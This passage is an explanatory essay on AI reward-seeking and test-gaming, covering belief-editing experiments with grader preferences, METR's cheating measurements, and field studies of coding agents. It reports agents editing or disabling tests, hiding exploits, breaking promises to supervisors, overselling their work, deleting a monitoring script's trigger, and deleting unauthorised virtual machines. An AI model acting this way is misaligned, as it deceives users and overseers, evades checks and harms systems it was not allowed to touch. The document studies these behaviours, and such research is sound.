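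The remedy was to teach the model both that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops. If the model learns both, it can't explain writing a comprehension as an attempt to please users.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers train two copies of the same model. Let $G$ be the grader, $D$ the other party, $f$ a feature such as using comprehensions, and $\neg f$ its opposite. The first copy learns that $G$ prefers $f$ and $D$ prefers $\neg f$, and the second learns the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a short account of the work for OpenAI's alignment blog, define the grader gap as

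$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is the share of a copy's programs that have the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader more than with the other party.

A difference in rates is hard to interpret when a model nearly always or almost never uses a feature, because the rate has little room to move. For most comparisons the researchers therefore use log-odds:

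$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

with $R_1$ and $R_2$ as the rates for the first and second copy. To avoid infinite values at 0 and 100 percent, they estimate each rate as $(k+1)/(n+2)$, where $k$ of $n$ programs have the feature. This is the same rule that gave the probability of heads in the coin-tossing example earlier.

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 79 of 98 programs and the second in 39 of 98. The estimated rates are 0.8 and 0.4, so the rate gap is 40 percentage points. The odds are 4 to 1 for the first copy and 2 to 3 for the second. Their ratio is 6, so the log-odds gap is $\ln 6$, about 1.8. If the rates were 0.99 and 0.95 instead, the rate gap would be only 4 points, but the log-odds gap would still be about 1.65.

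A simplified model shows what the comparison cancels out. Let $b$ be the model's own leaning towards the feature in log-odds, and let $g$ and $d$ be the pulls of the grader's and the other party's preferences. The first copy's log-odds are then $b+g-d$ and the second copy's are $b-g+d$, so

$$\Delta_f = 2(g-d).$$

The model's own preferences cancel out, leaving only the difference between the two parties' influence on it. A difference of zero could therefore mean that the model follows both parties equally or that it ignores both.

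### The four authorities

The researchers call any party whose preferences might guide the model an "authority". The first is an OpenAI grader that scores code during reinforcement learning. The second, OpenAI's leadership, represents the developer, and the third, "LLM users", represents the user. European Union law, in the form of an invented Digital Code Clarity Act, is a control, because a coding model has little reason to think about it.

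The "users" in this experiment are a worldwide community of programmers whose tastes the documents describe, not the person who writes the prompt. One document, for instance, is a company style guide which reports that developers everywhere have come to prefer code that catches errors. A typical test prompt doesn't mention style. It only asks for a function that picks out the names beginning with "A", so a model that writes the function in the grader's preferred style isn't disobeying anyone in the conversation.

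The style results are therefore only indirect evidence about how models treat instructions. They show whose known preference a model adopts when the instruction leaves a choice open. Adopting someone else's preference in that case does little harm to the person asking, and a model could do so and still obey an explicit request for single quotation marks.

### Models with known loyalties

The researchers first tried the method on models trained to serve a known authority, because nobody knows in advance which authority a real model serves. They made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The training examples came from office-like tasks in which the three authorities wanted different things. The researchers told the original model to serve one of them, kept the attempts in which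 it did, and rewrote the reasoning to present this loyalty as the model's own.

On a set of 100 short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. For example, when the researchers set the grader against users, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions differed by 81 points. The method also gave the right answer for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models on three more elaborate tests.

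The user-pleasing model was the exception, leaning slightly towards the grader on those three tests when the documents set the grader against users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the starting model rather than the training method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and OpenAI had trained it to rank its own policies above users' requests, so the new training had to overcome both tendencies. When asked directly, the user-pleasing model named users as its priority in 82 percent of answers, while the other two named their own authorities in 99 and 94 percent. It had also moved towards users on all four tests compared with the original model.

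These explanations are plausible, but one of the researchers' own checks fits them badly. On new tasks of the kind used in its training, the user-pleasing model sided with users in 72 percent of 54 attempts, no worse than the other two models' 67 and 70 percent. Its preference for users seems to have been real, at least in that setting. The failure also affects the comparison between grader and users, which matters most for the argument about instructions. The method is therefore more trustworthy for detecting that a model has moved towards or away from the grader than for deciding whether the model puts the grader or users first.

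### Four checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from the capabilities-focused training of o3, before any safety training. They finetuned each checkpoint separately for every combination of the six possible pairs of the four authorities, three style choices and two directions, which made 36 finetunes per checkpoint and 144 in all. They tested the finetuned models on 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these set the programming task in a story about alignment, in which the model might have to decide whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

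Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against each of the other three authorities (users, leadership and European law). The gaps among those three changed much less. If training had only made the model more responsive to whatever it read in documents, there would be no reason for the grader alone to gain. In the simplified model above, this pattern means the grader's pull grew relative to the other three. An equal decline in the other three pulls would produce the same pattern, but the model hardly ever mentioned those authorities at any checkpoint, so they probably had little influence to lose.

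The average hides a good deal of variation. For each evaluation, the researchers calculated the probability that the gap had really grown, given the number of programs they sampled:

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
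| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises with tools | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 evaluations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the ethical dilemmas, the grader's influence relative to users more likely fell than rose. Results were inconclusive for every pair on the tool-using exercises, the closest of the four to ordinary coding-agent work. The researchers don't know why, but these tasks may provoke less reward-seeking, or the model may be less likely to recall the documents while doing them. In the ten added evaluations, 20 of the 30 comparisons with the grader had a probability above 0.95.

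The figures of 1.000 overstate the certainty. Each rate comes from a single finetune, so the figures account for chance in the sampled programs but not for differences between finetunes. When the researchers repeated one finetune five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 points of one another, though any two repeats shared more than 80 percent of their documents.

### Choosing the grader or remembering only the grader

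The gap might have grown because later checkpoints are better at recalling what they read. When asked directly, every checkpoint identified the grader's preference, and nearly always identified the other authority's preference too. But during coding, the late checkpoint mentioned the planted facts more often than the early one. In the ten added evaluations, the share of attempts that mentioned them rose from about 1 percent to about 11 percent among those with the longest reasoning.

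To allow for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only attempts in which the model recalled a planted preference correctly. The average gap still grew against all three authorities, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this filter kept no more than 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's attempts on any of the added evaluations, and none on several. The trend also held when the researchers compared attempts with reasoning of similar length, and when they used plain rates instead of log-odds.

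The filter leaves a harder problem unsolved, because an attempt passes if the model correctly recalls either authority's preference, even if it thought only of the grader. This seems to be what usually happens. In the reasoning the researchers examined, the model mentioned the grader's preferences almost exclusively, rather than those of users, leadership or European law. In one published transcript, a late checkpoint remembers that the grader likes single quotation marks, doesn't remember that the leadership wants double ones, and uses single ones throughout.

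A model like that considered only the grader, so it didn't choose the grader over another authority. It still fits the researchers' definition of reward-seeking, since it thinks about its grader and acts on what it believes the grader wants. The style results are good evidence that training drew the model's attention to graders, but weaker evidence that the model would knowingly disregard a user to satisfy one.

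### Honesty that depends on the grader

A second experiment was about honesty instead of style. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then took a test in which it needed a supervisor's permission to proceed with a programming task. The supervisor gave permission only if the model promised never to use a certain file-editing tool, but the task couldn't be finished without that tool.

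| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late one. On Log Falsification, the test with readings above a permitted limit, the difference between the two beliefs' effects was also small early in training and large later.

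The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87 percent rate before it read the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. The leadership's demand for honesty made almost no difference in the first copy. The other copy changed much more. It mostly kept its promises once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done at any cost. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general.

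This experiment is closer to a real conflict case than the style tests are, because the model makes the promise in the conversation and deceives someone there by breaking it. In one transcript, which the researchers picked for illustration, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentions both authorities. It first states that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then states that the grader runs unit tests, which will fail unless the model edits the file, and concludes that the model should make the promise and break it.

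The result is limited partly because the planted documents describe situations much like the test, which makes them easy for the model to recall during it. The authority opposing the grader is also, again, a party in the documents, so the experiment measures how a belief about the grader affects a promise and doesn't vary what the supervisor asks for.

### Two reward hackers from Redwood Research

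Redwood Research supplied a test that Højmark and colleagues had not designed themselves. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both had learned to pass by changing the test files. The researchers compared each with its original version on the short Python tasks. They averaged the gap in the use of comprehensions over the three pairs that include the grader:

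| Model | Original | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Against users alone, the gap rose from 29 to 83 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 0 to 7 for Kimi. The other style choices and most of the other evaluations also showed increases. The main exception was Kimi on the test with the promise, where it almost never wrote code that catches errors, which made one of the three measures very imprecise. The measurements agree with the Redwood staff's independent impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to reward hack faster and more thoroughly than Kimi.

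The planted documents mention none of the tricks these models had learned, so a narrow habit of editing test files can't explain why a model would change its quotation marks to suit a grader. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy graders. The gpt-oss-120b hacker showed a similar tendency when researchers asked it simple questions about the planted preferences. In 23 of 96 attempts, it gave no usable answer because it went looking for a repository or website that might contain one, although it had no search tools.

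Yudelson and Ivanov, who trained reward hackers from the same two original models, likewise found that both sought reward more than before training. Yet their best guess, as described earlier, was a collection of hacks with only a mild inclination to use them. Even a mild inclination towards the grader could settle the choice of quotation mark nearly every time, because the model gives up nothing by choosing either one. A large gap in style therefore shows that the grader's preference reliably decides a choice when little else is at stake, but not how much a model would give up to satisfy it.

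The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b is harder to interpret. OpenAI had released this model for general use, with no special training in reward hacking. Its own reinforcement learning may have made it attentive to graders, or the documents about graders may be more convincing than those about users and European law. The model may also rank the grader highly because the grader belongs to OpenAI. The researchers saw some reasoning of this kind in the models they had trained to please one authority. That might explain a preference for the grader over users, but not over OpenAI's own leadership. Differences between the documents can distort any single measurement of the gap, but they are much less likely to explain a change between two versions of a model that read the same documents, so the increases are better evidence than the starting values.

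### The same conflict in a prompt

The researchers also tried the easier method of stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt. They first tested it on models instructed to favour one authority, and it correctly identified which one. Both early and late o3 checkpoints also leaned towards the grader, but this preference didn't grow consistently between them as expected. With the preferences in the user's message, the grader's lead over users rose from 56 to 69 points, while its lead over leadership went from 50 to 48. With the preferences in either of the two more privileged parts of the prompt, the grader's leads were larger at the early checkpoint.

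Five other tests that didn't rely on planted documents were just as inconclusive. The early checkpoint looked more reward-seeking on two, the late one on two, and they tied on the fifth. In one of the five, the user directly asked for the opposite of the style the grader rewarded, which is the conflict described in the argument about instructions.

Højmark and colleagues think that the late checkpoint's suspicion of its prompts distorts these results. Such tests can be fragile. When the preferences were in the user's message, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in the two comparisons, but it leaned slightly against the grader in both after the researchers added a line labelling the task a "subtle bug". The late o3 checkpoint also did worse than the early one on IFEval, a standard test of general instruction-following, so it may have responded less to everything in the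 prompt.

The researchers distrust the prompt method partly because it failed to show the increase they expected, and they count the document method's success in showing that increase in its favour. This reasoning may be circular. Checks on models with known loyalties can't show which method is more reliable, because both methods largely pass them. The Redwood models are better evidence for the document method, since they come from an outside group and the measurements agree with what Redwood had observed.

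### How far to trust a planted belief

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives a reason for caution about using synthetic documents to change a model's beliefs. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model seemed to accept this view, defending it in debates and approving of its own hacks. If it had really come to see hacking as harmless, learning to hack should not have made it worse in other ways. But when the researchers then rewarded it for hacking, it became more broadly misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

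Jose and Stastny found that documents could steer a model predictably when they added a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an old one. The style experiments carry less of this risk, because a model is unlikely to have strong existing associations about which quotation marks its grader rewards. Beliefs about whether graders reward honesty may conflict with much more of what it has already learned. Højmark and colleagues also measure behaviour soon after training on the documents, without the further reinforcement learning that exposed the problem in Llama. Still, a model that can repeat a planted belief may not have absorbed it as the researchers intended.

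One reader of the published work asked whether the method works only because no developer has yet trained models to be suspicious of documents. A researcher on the team replied that training on fake documents might well stop working as models form a more coherent picture of the world, and that even current models could probably learn to spot planted facts. An automated search of about 80,000 attempts, followed by manual checks, found one in which a model wondered whether the planted information was a trick, though the search could only detect doubts that a model wrote down. The same reader asked whether the method could measure other traits, such as flattery. The researcher thought it could, and suggested also using it to look for secret loyalties.

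Another reader pointed out that the experiment may have put OpenAI's leadership at a disadvantage. The o3 checkpoints had not yet been through the safety training that might teach a model to prioritize the developer's wishes, and it isn't very believable that a chief executive would care strongly about quotation marks. When the researchers asked the checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were, the late one gave slightly lower scores for all four authorities, with no sign that it had come to doubt the others more than the grader. They call this weak evidence, since a model's rating of a document may not match the document's effect in training. They also suggest a sharper test, not yet run, that would set the grader against Python's official style guide. If the model was only thinking harder about good code, it should follow the guide.

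The rising trend comes from one training run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues measured o3 only before its safety training, so the results don't show how much of the tendency remained in the version people used.

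## Whether the disposition carries over to ordinary use

Programmers use models trained in this way every day and mostly get what they ask for. This is the strongest evidence against the argument's fifth step, which says that the disposition carries over to other tasks. A model that always put its grader first would waste time on a bug fix looking for hidden tests that don't exist, and would abandon the request if it thought it had found one that required something else. The contrast between this behavior and what programmers get is especially sharp for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced in mid-2026.

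### Cheating on METR's tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to estimate Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

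METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task disallows. It detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's ability depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts:

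| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left no data for several informative long tasks, so Sol must have cheated every time it tried them.

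METR believes that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Some of the cheating may also not conflict with the instruction, since a model can exploit a bug that the prompt never mentions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the finding.

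### The same model in daily work

A programmer who uses Sol almost every day wrote in a 2026 essay that it doesn't cheat at all in their routine work. Much of that work is discussing software design, where there is no answer key and it is hard to say what cheating would mean. Sol's good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it handles conflicts between a request and a grader, because no such conflict arises.

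The coding tasks are better evidence, since the projects have tests that Sol could alter. Sol leaves them alone so reliably that the programmer often has to push it to delete tests that are no longer useful. Its usual fault is being too literal. It follows the wording of a specification even when that differs slightly from what the programmer meant, or it refuses to continue because something is technically ambiguous. Training with graders could also cause this fault, though it looks like the opposite of disregarding instructions. Hidden tests often require exact names and formats, so a model that learned to satisfy them might well become too literal.

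OpenAI's public service has safeguards that could cut off an attempt at hacking before the user saw it. The programmer can't recall Sol ever triggering them, and often watches which commands it runs. Users of the resulting software and its other contributors would also notice if it were bad. Still, the programmer has noticed some faults that training could plausibly have caused, such as Sol failing to mention flaws it has probably detected in its own work.

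### Recognising a graded task

The essay's proposed explanation is that models recognise tasks that look graded and pursue reward only on those tasks. A benchmark problem usually has a self-contained goal, a checkable result and an impersonal prompt. A working programmer writes in a personal style, changes the plan halfway through and asks questions with no definite answer. The models' behaviour is similar to that of someone who has left school. They still use the skills they learned for exams but don't try to work out how their manager would mark their work, though they might return to exam tactics if they had to sit another exam.

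Graded training tasks may keep a recognisable form, because the people who write them usually want the model to know what counts as success. Alignment tests differ in that their writers try to disguise them, and can change the disguise once models see through it.

A simple calculation shows how both sets of observations could be true of one model. Let $g$ be the share of sessions that the model takes to be graded, $h_g$ its rate of cheating in those sessions and $h_o$ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

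$$h=g\,h_g+(1-g)\,h_o.$$

Suppose the model cheats on half the tasks it thinks are graded and never on others. On a benchmark where every task looks graded, it cheats 50 percent of the time. If it mistakes one ordinary session in a hundred for a graded one, it cheats in 0.5 percent of ordinary sessions, and a person who had 200 sessions with it would have a 37 percent chance of never seeing it cheat. If the rate in ordinary use were 2 percent instead, that chance would be below 2 percent. One person's good experience can be strong evidence against frequent cheating, at least on that person's kind of work, but it is weak evidence against rare cheating.

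The programmer has also informally compared two setups, mostly with recent Claude models. In the first, Claude proposes solutions in a loop and sees a score for each, often from a judge that is also a Claude model. Claude then focuses on the score and finds solutions that meet the judge's criteria in ways the programmer doesn't want. In the second, Claude sees no scores. Instead, the programmer gives it the judge's criteria as a description of what he or she wants and asks it to use its own judgement. The results might score slightly worse with the judge, but the programmer finds them much better. However, the setups differ in more than appearance. Repeated scores also give a model information about the judge's weaknesses, which would help it exploit them whether or not the task resembled training.

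Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks, and the resulting model behaves much as the explanation predicts. It took whatever actions it believed would earn a high reward on the current task, even harmful or deceptive ones that the user clearly didn't want. But it appeared aligned when nothing in the context made reward or grading salient, and when the aligned action also earned the reward. The experiment shows that a model can behave well in ungraded work and still seek reward strongly elsewhere. It doesn't show that ordinary training has this result, because Anthropic selected the training tasks for their hacks.

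### Reflexes and flexible pursuit of reward

Training also leaves traces in ordinary use, such as stock phrases and claims of success that the work doesn't justify. The essay distinguishes two dispositions that might produce them. A reflex is a behaviour that training rewarded so consistently that the model now does it regardless of the evidence, while flexible pursuit of reward adapts to evidence about what will be rewarded. Reflexes resemble the narrow habits discussed earlier, but this distinction is about how a behaviour responds to new information.

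Claude Fable 5's mannerisms are an example of a reflex. A user can convince the model that a phrase annoys them, and it will explain clearly why the phrase fails, then use it again. If it were trying to please the user, or even a judge who cared whether the user was pleased, it would stop. By contrast, an OpenAI agent was pursuing a goal when it broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. It combined stolen credentials with previously unknown vulnerabilities to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. It could hardly have broken into a system it had never seen by following a fixed habit.

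Suppose a coding model often adds special cases to its code so that a test will pass. What it does after a user tells it something new about the tests depends on the disposition behind the habit:

| What the user says | Reflex | Flexible pursuit of reward | Following the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No test exists for this function." | Still adds special cases for likely test inputs | Stops if it believes the user; otherwise may look for a test | Writes the general function |
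| "The usual test doesn't matter here." | Still makes the test pass | Ignores the test if it believes the test no longer affects its score | Ignores the test |
| "A reviewer will reject any special cases." | Still adds them | Writes the general function, or hides the special cases | Writes the general function |

A model that keeps satisfying a test after the user has dismissed the test may be acting on reflex, or it may suspect that the test still counts. Changing what the grader rewards helps distinguish the two, because only a model that is flexibly pursuing reward would adapt to the new target. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 adapted this way when they edited its beliefs about the grader.

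A model that breaks an instruction by reflex is acting without any expectation about what the grader will reward, so it has not judged that the grader outranks the user. It would do the same even if stopping would satisfy both the user and the grader. Someone who sets out to go shopping on a Saturday but drives towards the office out of habit has likewise not decided that work matters more. The instruction is still broken, but the remedy is different. Telling the model that nobody will grade its work may change its behavior if it is flexibly pursuing reward, whereas a reflex probably needs further training.

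Some readers of the essay doubted that there is a sharp line between reflexes and reasoning about reward. More varied training could make reflexes depend on more features of the situation, until they are hard to tell from such reasoning. A model can also do some of this reasoning without writing it down, so a behaviour isn't necessarily a reflex just because the model doesn't mention graders.

### Graders that reward good behaviour

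Schoen, a co-author of the metagaming study, objected in the comments that the essay gives too much weight to one person's experience. Schoen said that most people find models reward hack fairly regularly in everyday coding, and that the belief-editing experiment shows models adapting to what they think the grader wants. The programmer agreed that models adapt in this way, but replied that the essay claims only that the behaviour depends on context. Schoen thought this claim was far weaker, and more reasonable, than the impression the essay gives. By the end, both accepted that reward-seeking occurs and varies with context, but they still disagreed about how much of it reaches ordinary users.

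Schoen also questioned the essay's explanation of Sol's skill at software design. The essay attributes it to fortunate generalisation, in which training on checkable tasks improved the model's judgement on uncheckable ones without the cheating carrying over. But AI companies also have models grade work against written criteria, called rubrics, and Schoen would be surprised if they never did this for software design. Another reader suggested that most of coding agents' helpful behaviour comes from reinforcement learning with complex rubrics and realistic prompts, some of which start in the middle of a real coding session. A model can't easily predict every criterion in such a rubric, so doing what a reasonable user would want may be its best way to score well.

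If this is right, ordinary work resembles a graded task whose grader mostly rewards what the user wants, so Sol's good conduct there couldn't show that it puts users above graders. Testing that would require requests where the likely rubric conflicts with what the user wants.

Another reader speculated that companies might finish by training on human experts' preferences between responses, including responses on hard tasks. The experts could select for both skill and good conduct. Companies publish too little about their training to show how much of the good behaviour comes from each source.

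### Long tasks with little supervision

Besides looking different from METR's tasks, the programmer's sessions involve frequent guidance, whereas a model working on a benchmark may run for hours without any. One reader described giving a model a few hundred test cases and telling it to keep working until they all passed. The model reported success, but it had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and hard-coded the answers to 10 others. The same reader saw little misbehaviour in closely supervised sessions.

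Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, describes similar trouble with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, the models skipped parts of the work and then said they had finished. Given a small project to reproduce a published experiment, Opus 4.5 often left out substantial parts without mentioning it, although Greenblatt had told it to be thorough. In long autonomous runs on very hard tasks, the models cheated quite often and didn't make this clear in their reports. Greenblatt says this usage is atypical and expects fewer problems when people work closely with a model on ordinary programming.

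Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that a mix of drives and rules of thumb causes most of it. The programmer who praised Sol regards these problems as reflexes, since they persist after the user objects. Some details suggest that the behavior depends more on circumstances than a reflex would. The models tended to skip the parts where they were likely to fail and where a program couldn't easily check the result. They also made excuses when an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, but responded readily to even a hint from a human. The models may have been adjusting to what they could get away with, though a habit learned from similar training tasks could have the same triggers.

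Difficulty may matter as much as supervision. One reader suggested that a model cheats only when honest work has failed. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a shortcut has the largest advantage when an honest repair is unlikely to succeed. It also fits METR's result, since none of Sol's attempts at several of the long tasks were honest.

Users can also bring a score into ordinary work. In *Chasing the Public Score*, a simulated user repeatedly presses a coding agent to improve its result on a test file whose answers are in the workspace. In a preliminary task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the answers within 10 rounds. The user had asked for a higher score, so this may have been an attempt to follow instructions. Even so, people who supervise an agent mainly by its score may recreate the conditions in which training rewarded shortcuts.

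### Rates in real use

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research organisation Transluce, provides the best field measurement. It covers about 8,600 real coding sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to check each session for overselling, which means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a test, review or other check without permission. A session counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching live software. Transluce then used GPT-5.6 Sol to challenge each severe verdict and screen out false alarms.

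| Source of sessions | Behaviour | Any case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The gap between the two sources shows how much the rate depends on who uses the agents and for what. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half the total, possibly because that person's instructions included explicit review rules that agents could break. If those 41 sessions had contained no severe evasion, the severe rate would have been about 1.1 percent. But many sessions had no check for the agent to evade, so the rate among sessions with a check must be higher than the table shows.

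Some agents clearly broke instructions. In one session, an agent was supposed to coordinate other agents, and a script blocked it from writing code itself. The agent deleted the script's trigger. In another, an agent noted that the user had explicitly asked for a workflow, then skipped it because the fix was small. Agents that disabled checks often called it "pragmatic" or "expedient". Training that rewards finished work could produce this attitude, but so could impatience copied from human text, and neither session shows an agent putting a grader's criteria above the user's wishes. The rates therefore measure misconduct from all causes. They are also weak evidence about Sol, because Claude Opus 4.6 ran nearly four-fifths of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged for monitor evasion.

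The judge had only the transcripts. Transluce found omissions hard to prove and, without the full codebase, couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered. Some users seemed to accept a skipped check by asking the agent to continue, so a few of the apparent violations may have been what they wanted.

OpenAI found that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in agentic coding. In one simulation based on internal traffic, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking and began deleting work on them. This serious breach in a realistic setting is evidence that Sol can be unsafe outside benchmarks. But there was no apparent grader, and Sol may simply have pushed too hard to finish the job.

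OpenAI's metagaming study also covered real traffic. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of sampled recent internal conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT turns from public use. These rates aren't comparable, because they come from different models and one is per conversation while the other is per turn. If metagaming occurred independently in 0.03 percent of turns, about 0.6 percent of 20-turn conversations would contain some.

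Both rates are far below the 58.3 percent that the finished o3 model reached on a test with an impossible coding task. The contrast fits the idea that models reason this way more often when a task looks graded, although OpenAI's researchers chose the test to put the model under pressure. The model showed no awareness that it was in deployment in any of the confirmed cases from real traffic. The rates exclude any reasoning that the monitor missed or that the models didn't write down.

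### What a controlled test would vary

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* comes closest to a controlled test of the graded-context explanation. The researchers used 270 pairs of prompts with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. In one prompt of each pair, they told the model that a script would check its answer, and in the other that a human would evaluate it. As Anthropic had done with its grading direction, they used the difference in internal activity between the two prompts to steer the model while it did other tasks. They could steer it towards either kind of grader.

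The model became more willing to let a person die in a fictional office scenario when steered towards the script, and less willing when steered towards the human. On tasks with an exploitable grading instruction, steering towards the human made its answers better but lowered its score. But on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with contradictory tests, the model hacked more when steered towards the human. It usually explained at length that the user had asked for all the tests to pass, so the researchers suspect that it expected the user to read the explanation, and perhaps that it had become more eager to please.

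One reader pointed out that the prompts changed both the grader and the standard of judgement, since the script checked whether an answer was correct while the human judged its overall quality. The reader separated the two and repeated some of the tests. On tasks with an exploitable grading instruction, a measure of reward hacking was 8 with strong steering towards a human grader and 30 with strong steering towards a machine. Changing only the standard of judgement moved it from 11 to 16. Who does the grading therefore seems to matter in itself, at least for this model. But every condition had a grader, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the difference between a benchmark and ordinary work.

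A fuller test would give one model the same repository, request and opportunity to cheat, and vary only how the task looks. The request would appear either in a terse template that mentions a score or as a message from a person in the middle of a real project. Researchers would need to vary difficulty, run length and the number of human check-ins separately, because these also differ between METR's tasks and daily programming. If the contrast arises because models recognize graded tasks, violations should fall when the template is removed, even on hard tasks with no supervision. If models cheat mainly as a last resort, difficulty should matter much more than the template.

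The experiment should also give the model the earlier table's statements that no test exists, that the usual test is irrelevant, or that a reviewer will reject special cases. People would then have to inspect the finished code, because a model that has learned to satisfy automatic checks might satisfy the experiment's own checks in the same way.

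## What training on instruction-following changes

Besides rewarding models for passing tests, developers show them how to respond to requests and reward them for complying, which is partly why coding agents mostly do what programmers ask. If graded tasks teach a model to treat an instruction as a clue to its score, this other training might undo that lesson, depending largely on who decides whether the model has complied.

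### From imitation to graded compliance

Supervised instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce good responses to a large set of requests. It involves no score, so there is no grader to satisfy. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as better by a person or another model. It makes the preferred response more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's choices and then scores new responses. *RAIN-Merging* (2026), a paper on improving instruction-following in reasoning models, credits RLHF with making OpenAI's InstructGPT follow users' intentions more reliably. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs.

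A newer approach scores compliance directly. A program can check that a response has fewer than 500 words or contains no commas. For requirements that need judgement, such as a friendly tone, a language model grades the response against a checklist or rubric. Training then works as it does for coding agents, with compliance checks in place of unit tests.

When a coding task comes from a project's history, the tests exist whatever the prompt says. In compliance training, the developer derives the checks from the instruction. Let $C(x)$ be the checks that a program or model derives from instruction $x$. In the expected-grade rule given earlier, nearly all the probability then falls on $T=C(x)$, and the best-scoring action is

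$$a^*(x,o)=\arg\max_a R_{C(x)}(a).$$

If the user asks for five bullet points instead of three, the grader checks for five. A policy that ignored the instruction's wording would fail most tasks, so training makes the instruction a very strong predictor of reward.

The $C(x)$ in the formula is only the grader's interpretation of the instruction. If the checks leave out part of the request, a model loses no reward by skipping it. If including that part would make the other requirements harder to meet, training favours skipping it. Where the checks capture everything the user wanted, the reward can't favour following the instruction over satisfying the grader.

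### Gains from better checks

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes using checklists for preference training. For each of 130,000 requests from real conversations, a language model reads several responses of varying quality and writes a checklist of weighted yes-or-no questions about the ways a response could fail. A judge model then scores pairs of new responses on each question, and a program helps with questions that code can check, such as how often a letter occurs. DPO trains the model on the pairs whose scores differ most on at least one question.

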